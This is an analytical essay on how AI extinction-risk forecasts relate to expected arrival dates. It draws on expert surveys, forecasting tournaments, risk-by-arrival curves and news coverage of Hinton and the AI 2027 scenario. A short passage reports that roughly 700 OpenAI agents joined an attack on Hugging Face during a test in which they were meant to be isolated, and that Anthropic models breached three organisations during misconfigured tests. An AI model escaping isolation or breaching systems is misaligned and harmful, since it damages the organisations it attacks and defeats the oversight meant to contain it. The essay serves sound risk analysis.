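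The wording of a question can change the estimate just as much. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was by certain years, and asked the other half in what year HLMI would reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. That gap is larger than the thirteen-year change between the surveys. AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys and combined the answers, so the format doesn't explain the change, but switching formats between surveys could easily have changed the estimate even if respondents' views had stayed the same.

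In 2019, another team resurveyed some of the people who had taken part in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with AI Impacts' medians of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. These figures are poor evidence that researchers became less worried and then more worried again, because the questions and the people both changed. The 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks, while AI Impacts asks about every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also cautions that the 2019 team reworded many of the questions.

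### Metaculus dates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and see other users' combined forecast. In 2023 its median date for AGI was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026, some of its AGI dates had moved later again.

Someone whose median date for AGI is 2039 probably already thinks AGI by 2100 is very likely, so moving that date by eight years would hardly change her estimate of catastrophe by 2100. If a combined forecast of extinction by 2100 had risen or fallen by half over these years, changes in AGI dates alone could not plausibly explain it, though they might explain a similar change in a forecast of extinction by 2050.

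The change of date is not by itself evidence about the risk given arrival. Different users may answer the AGI and extinction questions, and the users who answer either one may change over time. Nobody will be around to score an extinction forecast if extinction happens, so a user who wants a good record has little reason to give a high number, even if she believes it. This incentive affects the level of the forecast more than its changes, unless the share of users who care about their records also changes.

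### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, in which superforecasters and several kinds of expert estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians.

| Group | Participants | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 59, together with the AI experts | 2% |
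| AI experts | | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 15 | 4.75% |

The highest median, from the general experts, is 12.5 times the lowest, from the superforecasters. Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive by 2100 are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the general experts were certain that it would, and both groups agreed on the risk given arrival, the superforecasters would have to put the chance of arrival at about 8%.

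A later panel from the same institute makes this even harder to believe. In spring 2026, its superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% to AGI arriving before 2100, the same as its experts. The panel and the tournament had different participants, and in 2022 superforecasters may well have expected AGI to arrive later. Still, most of the disagreement in the tournament was probably about what happens after AGI arrives.

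The superforecasters Robins cites gave 2.4% for 2100, over six times the tournament's 0.38%. But their question, unlike the tournament's, wasn't limited to extinction, so we can't tell from the two figures whether superforecasters became more worried.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

After the tournament, the institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute brought together 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical, and published the results in 2024. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

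The institute also asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's figure was therefore a third higher than the sceptics', whereas for the shorter period it had been more than 150 times as high.

The longer period is only part of the reason. The second question was also broader, covering major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. Someone could expect AI to make people miserable in the 2300s without expecting it ever to destroy humanity's potential, so we can't conclude that the sceptics expected the same catastrophe as the worried group at a later date.

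The results show that a forecaster can give a tiny figure for 2100 without thinking advanced AI is safe. If a sceptic expects serious harm to develop gradually over centuries, most of it would fall after 2100 even if AI arrives this century. Progress that brought arrival forward by ten years would then barely change her figure for 2100. She would change it much only if she came to expect the harm itself to happen faster.

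### The expert panel of 2026

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a very good human professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the human labour.

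The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is earlier than the date by which they give AGI an even chance overall. Their conditional forecast puts 25% of the probability before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily. This is only approximate because the calculation multiplies medians. Comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts date of 2042, which has no such condition, would understate the gap by about seven years,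 even ignoring the difference between AGI and HLMI.

The superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. They also expect that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours; the experts expect this by 2030. A forecaster can evidently expect rapid progress and still put a low probability on extinction, as the tournament's superforecasters did.

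Many of the panel's members answer the same question twice, which is its best feature for tracking changes. Panelists estimated the size of AI's impact on society by 2040 in the first wave, in summer 2025, and again nine months later. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership can't explain these increases, because the institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves.

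Even so, nobody can tell how much of these rises comes from AI's arrival and how much from anything else, because the question has an end date and doesn't separate AI's arrival from its impact afterwards. Higher levels on the scale also don't mean worse outcomes, since a cure for most diseases could rank as high as a catastrophe. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

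Comparing the same people is especially valuable on this panel because its members disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If some members dropped out and others joined, the panel's medians could move a good deal without any new evidence about AI.

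### A group that is already nearly sure of arrival

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They also estimated the year by which AGI had an even chance of existing, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and the latest was 2045.

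Someone who gives AGI an even chance by 2045 at the latest will usually think it very likely by 2100, so these estimates must be close to saturation. If every respondent puts arrival by 2100 at 95% or more and has a flat risk curve, and the lag is short, raising that chance to 100% would increase each total by at most about 5% of its value. The median could then rise from 25% to at most about 26.3%. The problem with medians in the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo doesn't arise here, because no one's total can move far enough to matter. If the next such survey gave a median of 35% from the same people, nearly all of the rise would have to come from something other than a higher chance of arrival by 2100.

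That something needn't be AI, because the question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause. It might also be a change in what respondents mean by disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another counted as disempowerment only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive.

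The choice of respondents limits what their answers show about specialists in general. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes an older survey of 44 people, but any difference between its results and the summit's could simply reflect who answered.

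Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk higher, though the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). The 2100 deadline can't explain much of this, since nearly everyone should be confident that AGI will arrive by then. Respondents may think that AI arriving in 2030 would be more dangerous than the same AI arriving in 2045. Or the people most impressed by AI may expect it sooner and fear it more, without believing that the date itself affects the risk.

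## Whether earlier arrival itself raises the risk given arrival

Someone who concludes that AI will be more dangerous because it may arrive sooner is assuming that the risk given arrival falls as the arrival date gets later. If the risk is the same whatever the date, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if the risk rises with later dates, earlier arrival would make AI safer.

### How steep the curve might be

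When Lifland posted his curve in September 2022, he asked other people for theirs, and about forty answered for each arrival period. In October, Metaculus, a forecasting site, posted the same question as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). A month before Lifland's post, McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, had proposed a straight line that starts at 50% in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point a year. His line is about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, while the others are about AGI.

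| AGI arrives | Lifland | Median answer in his thread | Metaculus | McAleese's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% | 50% | 48% (2024) |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 74% | 50% | 45% (2027) |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 65% | 28% | 37% (2035) |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 45.5% | 16% | 22% (2050) |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% | 15% | 12% (2060) |

(The thread medians leave out the second vote of someone who admitted voting twice. Another apparent double vote could change them by up to three points.)

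All four curves slope downwards, but by very different amounts. Bringing AGI forward from 2050 to 2035 would raise the risk by five points on Lifland's curve, 12 on Metaculus's, 15 on McAleese's and about 20 on the thread's. The effect also depends on the dates, since on the Metaculus curve moving arrival from 2080 to 2050 adds one point, while moving it from 2035 to 2027 adds 22.

The people in Lifland's thread gave risks from 3% to 96% for arrival in the 2030s. But they mostly agreed that later arrival meant lower risk, and only two gave a higher risk for the latest period than for the earliest. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave 12% for arrival in 2025–2030 and 4% for arrival after 2060, and another forecaster gave 95% for the earliest period and 50% for the latest. This is a small group of forum readers who chose to answer, many of them already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak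 evidence about what other experts think.

A curve can slope down because more time makes AI safer, or because late arrival is a sign that AI was going to be safer anyway. For example, AI might arrive late because each improvement is hard to make, which would also give people more time to react to each one. McAleese's line covers only the first reason, since he asks what a delay would do. The thread's answers could reflect both. Both reasons are relevant when interpreting a forecast, but only the first should affect a decision about whether to slow AI down.

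### Why more time might make AI safer

McAleese begins by asking how likely a superintelligence built immediately would be to cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks the answer could be 90% or higher if nobody had worked on alignment. For a lower limit he uses Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk. Researchers had done some alignment work by 2022, but not much, so he settles on 50%. (Ord's 10% is a fixed-date figure, so the risk given arrival behind it must be at least a little higher.)

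The slope of one point a year is another guess, equivalent to saying that alignment would take about fifty years to solve. McAleese lists three factors that would affect the shape of the curve. Researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, which makes it steep early on. But the number of researchers is growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn which methods will produce the first superintelligence, which both make it steeper later. He guesses that the three combine into a roughly straight line, and adds that the average rate would be linear even if progress were uneven. Any curve has an average slope between its two ends, but that average doesn't show how much safer AI would become between 2035 and 2050.

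The third factor might matter more than a straight-line model implies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also assumes that the risk falls as the launch date gets later, but he expects progress in reducing it to be fastest after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and then very slow progress.

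If Bostrom is right, a year between building AGI and deploying it lowers the risk much more than an extra year before anyone can build it. The risk would then depend heavily on whether developers pause and only modestly on the arrival date. For many of the cases he models, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly. However, he is weighing the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of old age or disease while waiting, so he isn't only trying to minimize the risk from AI.

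Lifland has a similar doubt about longer waits. He divides his 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three cases:

- **10%:** Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough.
- **20%:** People solve it mostly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems.
- **20%:** The technical work succeeds with a lot of help from governance and coordination, which slow AI down and give researchers time with systems that are useful to study but not too dangerous.

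He says the arrival date probably matters little in the first case. It matters most in the second, where later arrival gives researchers more time and lets the field grow. But he notes that later arrival might, under some assumptions, leave less time to work with powerful systems.

In the third case, he isn't sure whether later arrival helps or hurts. Coordination could be harder if the developers leading the race by then weren't worried about alignment. He guesses that later arrival is slightly better, because it probably brings more warning shots (accidents or near misses that alert people to the danger).

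Lifland concludes that timing matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". His estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 35% for the earliest arrivals to 55% for the latest, but this may understate how much timing matters. If the easy case contributes 10 percentage points throughout, the combined chance of avoiding catastrophe in the two cases that require hard work nearly doubles, from 25% to 45%.

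*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives further reasons to expect lower risk with later arrival. This research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The later dates allow eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity, and more growth in the number of people working on safety. Governments would also have longer to notice the problem and fund work on it. The note says later arrival quite likely lowers the risk of AI takeover, but doesn't estimate by how much.

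Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that earlier arrival raises the risk. Today's AI systems learn from human writing first, so they understand human values well, and developers can build on that in later training. Future systems might instead learn from scratch by winning strategy games, and Forethought thinks getting them to adopt human goals would be much harder. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from today's methods, which may be unusually safe. But this is a reason to expect higher risk from later arrival only if developers are likely to change methods and the new methods are likely to be less safe.

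### Rivals and spare computing power

Apart from the dangers of a world without superintelligence, McAleese's main argument against waiting is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. At first, only a few rich companies or governments could afford to build a superintelligence. If nobody built one for a while, cheap and powerful hardware would accumulate, creating a "hardware overhang". Small teams without safety staff could then try to build one, and regulators would find them harder to monitor. In the worst case, anybody could build one on a home computer.

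An overhang arises when the necessary hardware becomes affordable long before anyone builds the AI, perhaps because researchers lack an important idea or governments have banned large training runs. A late arrival date doesn't by itself produce one. If AI arrives in 2050 because the necessary computers were too expensive until then, there will be few competitors and little spare hardware. So the number of competitors depends less on the year than on how long the hardware has been affordable when somebody builds the AI.

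An overhang could also make AI improve faster after it arrives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. According to the post, early arrival seems to make coordination easier and leaves less spare computing power, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff gives people time to solve safety problems by experiment.

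Forethought agrees that a slow takeoff is safer but thinks a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives late. If each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, AI will take longer to arrive and improve more slowly afterwards. Forethought also expects AI to speed up software research before it speeds up chip production, and software can improve much faster than factories can expand. On this view, an early takeoff is likely to be fast and rely on software, while a later one is more likely to depend on building more chips.

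These arguments assume different reasons for the delay. Forethought is probably right if AI is late because progress is hard, but Altman's argument seems stronger if the cause is a ban that leaves chipmakers free to continue. Specialists also disagree about how much AI could accelerate its own development, according to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which describes a pilot survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

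Even if early arrival made takeoff slower, it would make AI safer only if the extra time during takeoff were worth more than the years lost beforehand. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it is, but acknowledges that waiting longer could be more beneficial. It also notes that the link between early arrival and a small overhang might not hold over long enough periods.

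Competition between countries is another reason to prefer early arrival. Forethought expects an American company to be the first to automate AI research if that happens by 2027, but thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead if it happens in 2045. Two equally matched rivals might be more tempted to skip safety precautions than one clear leader. But a later date also gives them more time to reach an agreement, which is why Lifland's doubt about coordination is hard to resolve.

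### Other dangers during the wait

McAleese considers total existential risk, which includes catastrophes unrelated to AI. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more years there are in which humanity could suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic without its help. This is a reason to want AI sooner, but not to think early AI is less dangerous. A pandemic that destroyed civilisation in 2045 would prevent AI from arriving in 2050, but it wouldn't change the risk curve, which assumes that AI arrives.

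The arrival date can still affect the risk indirectly. As McAleese says, a war or severe climate change could damage relations between countries and make them develop AI more recklessly. A longer wait leaves more time for such an event, which might raise the risk given late arrival.

To work out whether waiting is worthwhile overall, McAleese separates dangers that build up every year, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, from dangers that come with a particular event, such as the invention of a new technology. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the first kind at about 0.003% a year combined. He expects a year of alignment research to reduce AI risk by one percentage point, which is roughly 300 times as much.

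Dangerous new technologies are the harder case. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and, among other dangers from human activity, 1 in 30 for unforeseen ones and 1 in 50 for the rest, or about 8% in total. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other dangers are growing or exceed the risk from AI.

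But the danger each extra year adds is more useful here than the totals. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is 0.08 points a year, about a twelfth of the one point of AI risk that McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove. Even if alignment research had diminishing returns and removed 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting would keep reducing total risk for more than a century.

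This calculation assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time, which it probably isn't. Bostrom and Forethought both suggest that the years just before superintelligence could be especially dangerous, because weaker AI might help people design pathogens, or the race to build superintelligence might lead to war. If those years were twelve times as dangerous as Ord's average, spending another year in them would cancel the benefit of the research.

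A broader definition of catastrophe can also change the shape of the curve. Two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. One gave 0.21 for automated AI research in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave much lower figures of 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but both rated 2035 highest. They thought the early date made it more likely that a handful of people would seize power, and that the late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. Forethought warns that the same exercise on another day could have given a different order. Still, if these outcomes count as catastrophes, the risk curve might fall and then rise.

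AI researchers don't agree about the best pace either. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, slightly more respondents preferred faster progress (about 38%) than slower over the next five years. Faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner, so researchers who prefer it may still think early AI would be more dangerous.

### What the panel's scenarios measure

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how dangerous AI would be if progress were slow or rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of this survey, the panel's ninth wave. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

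The main question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts' median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Part of the fivefold difference between the rapid and slow scenarios comes from when advanced AI arrives. These figures all estimate risk by a fixed date, and in the slow scenario advanced AI might not have arrived by 2050, or even by 2100. They therefore don't show that rapid progress makes advanced AI five times as dangerous once it arrives.

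You can get a rough idea of how large it is by guessing the arrival probabilities. Suppose arrival is certain by 2030 in the rapid scenario, while in the slow scenario it has a 30% chance by 2050 and a 70% chance by 2100. These last two guesses are a little below the 40% and 80% implied by the panel's forecasts in the previous wave, which didn't assume slow progress. Kitagawa's average then gives this split:

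| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied risk given arrival, slow progress | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Risk given arrival, rapid progress | 5% | 10% |
| Arrival effect | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Risk effect | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |

Most of the gap between the estimates for 2050 comes from earlier arrival. Advanced AI probably arrives by 2100 in either scenario, so most of the gap for that date seems to come from greater risk given arrival.

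Even that overstates the slope, because it ignores the lag between AI's arrival and a catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, AI arrives by 2030 but the estimate still doubles between 2050 and 2100, so the experts evidently think a catastrophe could come decades after arrival. If AI arrived around 2070 in the slow scenario, only thirty years would remain before 2100. Suppose that in both scenarios half of catastrophes come within twenty years of arrival and the rest are spread evenly over the next fifty. Then only 60% of the slow scenario's risk would fall before 2100, and its eventual risk given arrival would be about 4.8% instead of 2.9%. The rapid scenario would be about twice as dangerous as the slow one, rather than five times.

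This estimate is rough. The experts' medians may not multiply or divide exactly, and weaker AI could cause some of these catastrophes before advanced AI arrives. The scenarios also differ in more than the arrival date, because an expert told that progress has been slow may assume that AI will keep improving slowly after it arrives. The written explanations do give some support to the idea that the risk given arrival is lower when AI arrives later. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

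The panel also considered other harms, some of which don't require advanced AI at all:

- **A smaller disaster:** The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. This question didn't specify a scenario.
- **Cybercrime:** The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.
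- **Authoritarianism:** With rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without a scenario, experts expected little change.

The panel's overall estimate of catastrophe could also rise without anyone changing their estimate of the risk within either scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier wave, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the average expert moved ten percentage points from slow to rapid, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would rise by about 0.8 points, using the medians above.

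### Moving along the curve or revising it

Suppose a forecaster who accepts Lifland's curve starts to expect AGI in 2035 instead of 2050. Her estimate of the risk given arrival rises from 50% to 55% because she has moved to an earlier point on the same curve. She could also have reached 55% by keeping her date of 2050 and revising the curve, if she had decided that AGI arriving then would be riskier than she had thought. If she reported only that her estimate of the risk given arrival was now 55%, readers could not tell which change she had made.

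People can revise the curve without learning anything new about when AI will arrive. Someone who adopted McAleese's line in 2022 would have expected the risk given arrival to fall from 50% to 46% by 2026. If she decided in 2026 that four years of research had achieved nothing, she would keep it at 50%. If she then expected progress of a point a year, her estimate for arrival in 2040 would rise from 32% to 36%.

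Some news affects both the expected arrival date and the estimated risk given arrival. In 2026, as AI capabilities improved rapidly, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a July test in which they were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed that same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

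The skill shown in these attacks is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. The agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do, which may be a reason to think advanced AI will be more dangerous, especially if it arrives soon and developers are still using similar methods. This behavior also weakens Forethought's suggestion that today's methods might be unusually safe. But a forecaster who already expected incidents like these has little reason to revise her curve, and one who thinks they will lead to better precautions might lower it, as Robins partly did.

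Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of arriving in 2035, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it arrives then, and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, with a 20% risk. Ignoring any lag between arrival and catastrophe, her estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. After a year of rapid progress and alarming incidents, she changes the arrival probabilities to 60% and 30% and raises both risks by five points. Her estimate rises to 28.5%. Splitting this 8.5-point increase by arrival year gives an arrival effect and a risk effect of 4.25 points each.

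Dividing her totals by her overall chance of arrival would show her average risk given arrival rising from 25% to 31.7%. Five of those 6.7 percentage points come from revising the curve, and the other 1.7 come from expecting AI sooner.

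## Commentary that read earlier arrival as greater danger

News reports about AI forecasts often present a new arrival date as if it were a new estimate of the danger, without addressing whether AI is riskier if it arrives earlier.

### Hinton's 10–20%

In December 2024, the Guardian reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had just received a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, now thought AI was more likely to wipe out humanity within thirty years. He had previously put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and now put it at 10–20%. The Guardian linked the change to the pace of AI development, which he called "much faster" than he had expected. Macao News (2024) also attributed it to the speed of progress, under the headline *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely*.

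Hinton's answers on BBC radio were less clear. Asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance, he said, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, remarked that the number was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, adding that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. This reason for worry applies whenever superintelligence arrives, so it concerns the risk given arrival. ZME Science quoted his first answer as "10% to 20%", without the "Not really".

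Hinton had brought his arrival dates forward, but he did so mostly in early 2023. The table converts his statements into calendar years.

| When he spoke | Time until advanced AI | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, on his earlier view | 20 to 50 years | 2043–2073 |
| March 2023, on his new view | 20 years or less | by 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029–2044 |

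The marketing news site PPC Land called the April 2025 estimate a significant acceleration from two years earlier. But he had taken only one year off each end of his May 2023 range while two years passed, so the range moved one calendar year later. He also said there was a good chance of ten years or less, so he may have moved some probability towards the early end.

Reports of that interview differ on what would arrive. PPC Land refers to superintelligence arriving in ten years or less, while Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, refers to AGI.

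The thirty-year window starts when the forecast is made, so it ends in 2053 for a forecast made in 2023 and in 2054 for one made in December 2024. That extra year hardly matters to someone who expects superintelligence by the early 2040s. A change in the conditions attached to the forecast could matter more. The web page for IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, an index of AI risk from a Swiss business school, lists Hinton's earlier figure as a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. His answer on the radio did not include that condition.

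Hinton didn't say how likely he thought it was that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years, so his statements give only a range for the risk effect. The table applies Kitagawa's average to three possible values of his earlier arrival probability. It assumes that the risk curve is flat, that the lag is short, and that by December 2024 he put arrival within the window at 95%.

| Earlier arrival probability | Earlier risk given arrival | Risk effect if his total stayed at 10% | Risk effect if his total rose to 20% |
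|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | −6.9 points | +0.8 points |
| 70% | 14.3% | −3.1 points | +5.6 points |
| 90% | 11.1% | −0.5 points | +9.2 points |

Hinton could have come to think superintelligence was much less dangerous, much more dangerous or about as dangerous as before. The bottom row probably fits him best if he gave the 10% after bringing his dates forward, since someone who expects AI in 5 to 20 years already thinks it very likely within 30. In that case, earlier arrival would account for less than one percentage point of a rise to 20%, contrary to what the coverage suggested. But 10–20% includes 10%, so by "Not really" he may simply have meant that his estimate hadn't changed.

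By April 2025 Hinton's 10–20% referred to AI taking control from people, and neither PPC Land nor Nolan gives an end date for it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still gives his estimate as 10–20% in September 2026, alongside 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also without end dates. It also quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A guess this rough could easily stay the same while the beliefs behind it changed, or move by a few points for no particular reason.

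Hinton has given two reasons for a higher risk given arrival. In the April 2025 interview, he said that AI agents are more dangerous than AI that only answers questions, because agents can do things in the world. Nolan also reports Hinton's view that takeover is more likely if companies keep putting profit first. Neither reason depends on when AI arrives. But according to the summary above Nolan's article, a profit-driven arms race "may be speeding up the danger", which could mean that the danger will come sooner, be greater, or both.

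### When the AI 2027 dates moved later

If earlier arrival doesn't make AI more dangerous, it is also a mistake to conclude that later arrival makes it safer. The press had an occasion to make that mistake around January 2026, after the *AI 2027* forecasters published later dates.

*AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Lifland and other colleagues. AI learns to do the work of programmers in 2027, then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. It kills everyone in one ending, while in the other governments intervene and humanity survives. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gives the revised dates as the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and about 2034 for superintelligence.

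Most attention went to the forecast date for an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. An automated coder is a milestone on the way to superintelligence, but a forecast of when it arrives doesn't include an estimate of what superintelligence would do to people.

Several headlines implied that Kokotajlo had forecast the end of the world and then changed the date. The Guardian ran *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the business magazine Inc. ran *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline*. The forecasters' organisation, AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these and two other articles "make substantial errors in their reporting". According to eWeek,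 Kokotajlo had also pointed out that 2027 was only a central estimate when the scenario came out.

A headline about a delay can still be right about a fixed-date figure, since catastrophe by 2030 becomes less likely if superintelligence takes longer. *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, went further, opening with the statement that Kokotajlo "has adjusted his prediction about the potential danger of advanced AI". The rest of that sentence is about how long AI will take to program autonomously, so the only prediction it describes is about timing.

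eWeek's article is more mixed. It tells readers to "reel in the panic for a minute", and jokes that 2027 was a pessimistic forecast if you happen to enjoy the human race. But it also says that the most dramatic risks have not vanished, that the update doesn't predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity, and that the problem of making advanced AI act in people's interests is still unsolved. Anyone who read to the end would have had what they needed to correct the first impression.

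Malcolm Murray, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, told eWeek that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, said in the same article that "you can't just drop a superintelligent computer" into military or government structures. Murray's point could be a reason to expect later arrival, but Castagna's is about what happens after superintelligence exists. If she is right, the lag between arrival and catastrophe might be longer, and the risk given arrival might be lower. The article therefore gives reasons to think AI less dangerous, but they are separate from the revised dates.

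There is no sign that Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger fell. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and none of these reports includes a newer figure. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk given arrival at 70% and lowers her probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 60% to 35%, but keeps it at 90% for 2100. Her estimate of catastrophe by 2030 falls from 42% to 24.5%, while her estimate for 2100 stays at 63%. She has some reason to worry less about the next few years, but no new reason to think superintelligence would be less dangerous when it arrives.

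The format of *AI 2027* probably made the confusion more likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors tried to choose what they thought most likely for timelines, misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. The judgements about timing and misalignment were separate. But readers met both in a single story with a year in its title, so they could naturally suppose that a change to the year also changed the ending.

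In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Anyone who had taken the January news to mean that AI was safer would now have had to conclude that it was more dangerous, although both updates were about how fast AI was improving.

Some commentators described the January change accurately. The technology publication Capacity headlined its article *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, which correctly identifies the timeline as what changed. A writer for The NESS (2026), the site of the New England Skeptical Society, treats the dates as a minor criticism of the scenario: "OK – add 20 years to the scenario. Does that make you feel much better?" The writer adds that the amount of time still matters, because people need it to anticipate the problems and think about fixes.

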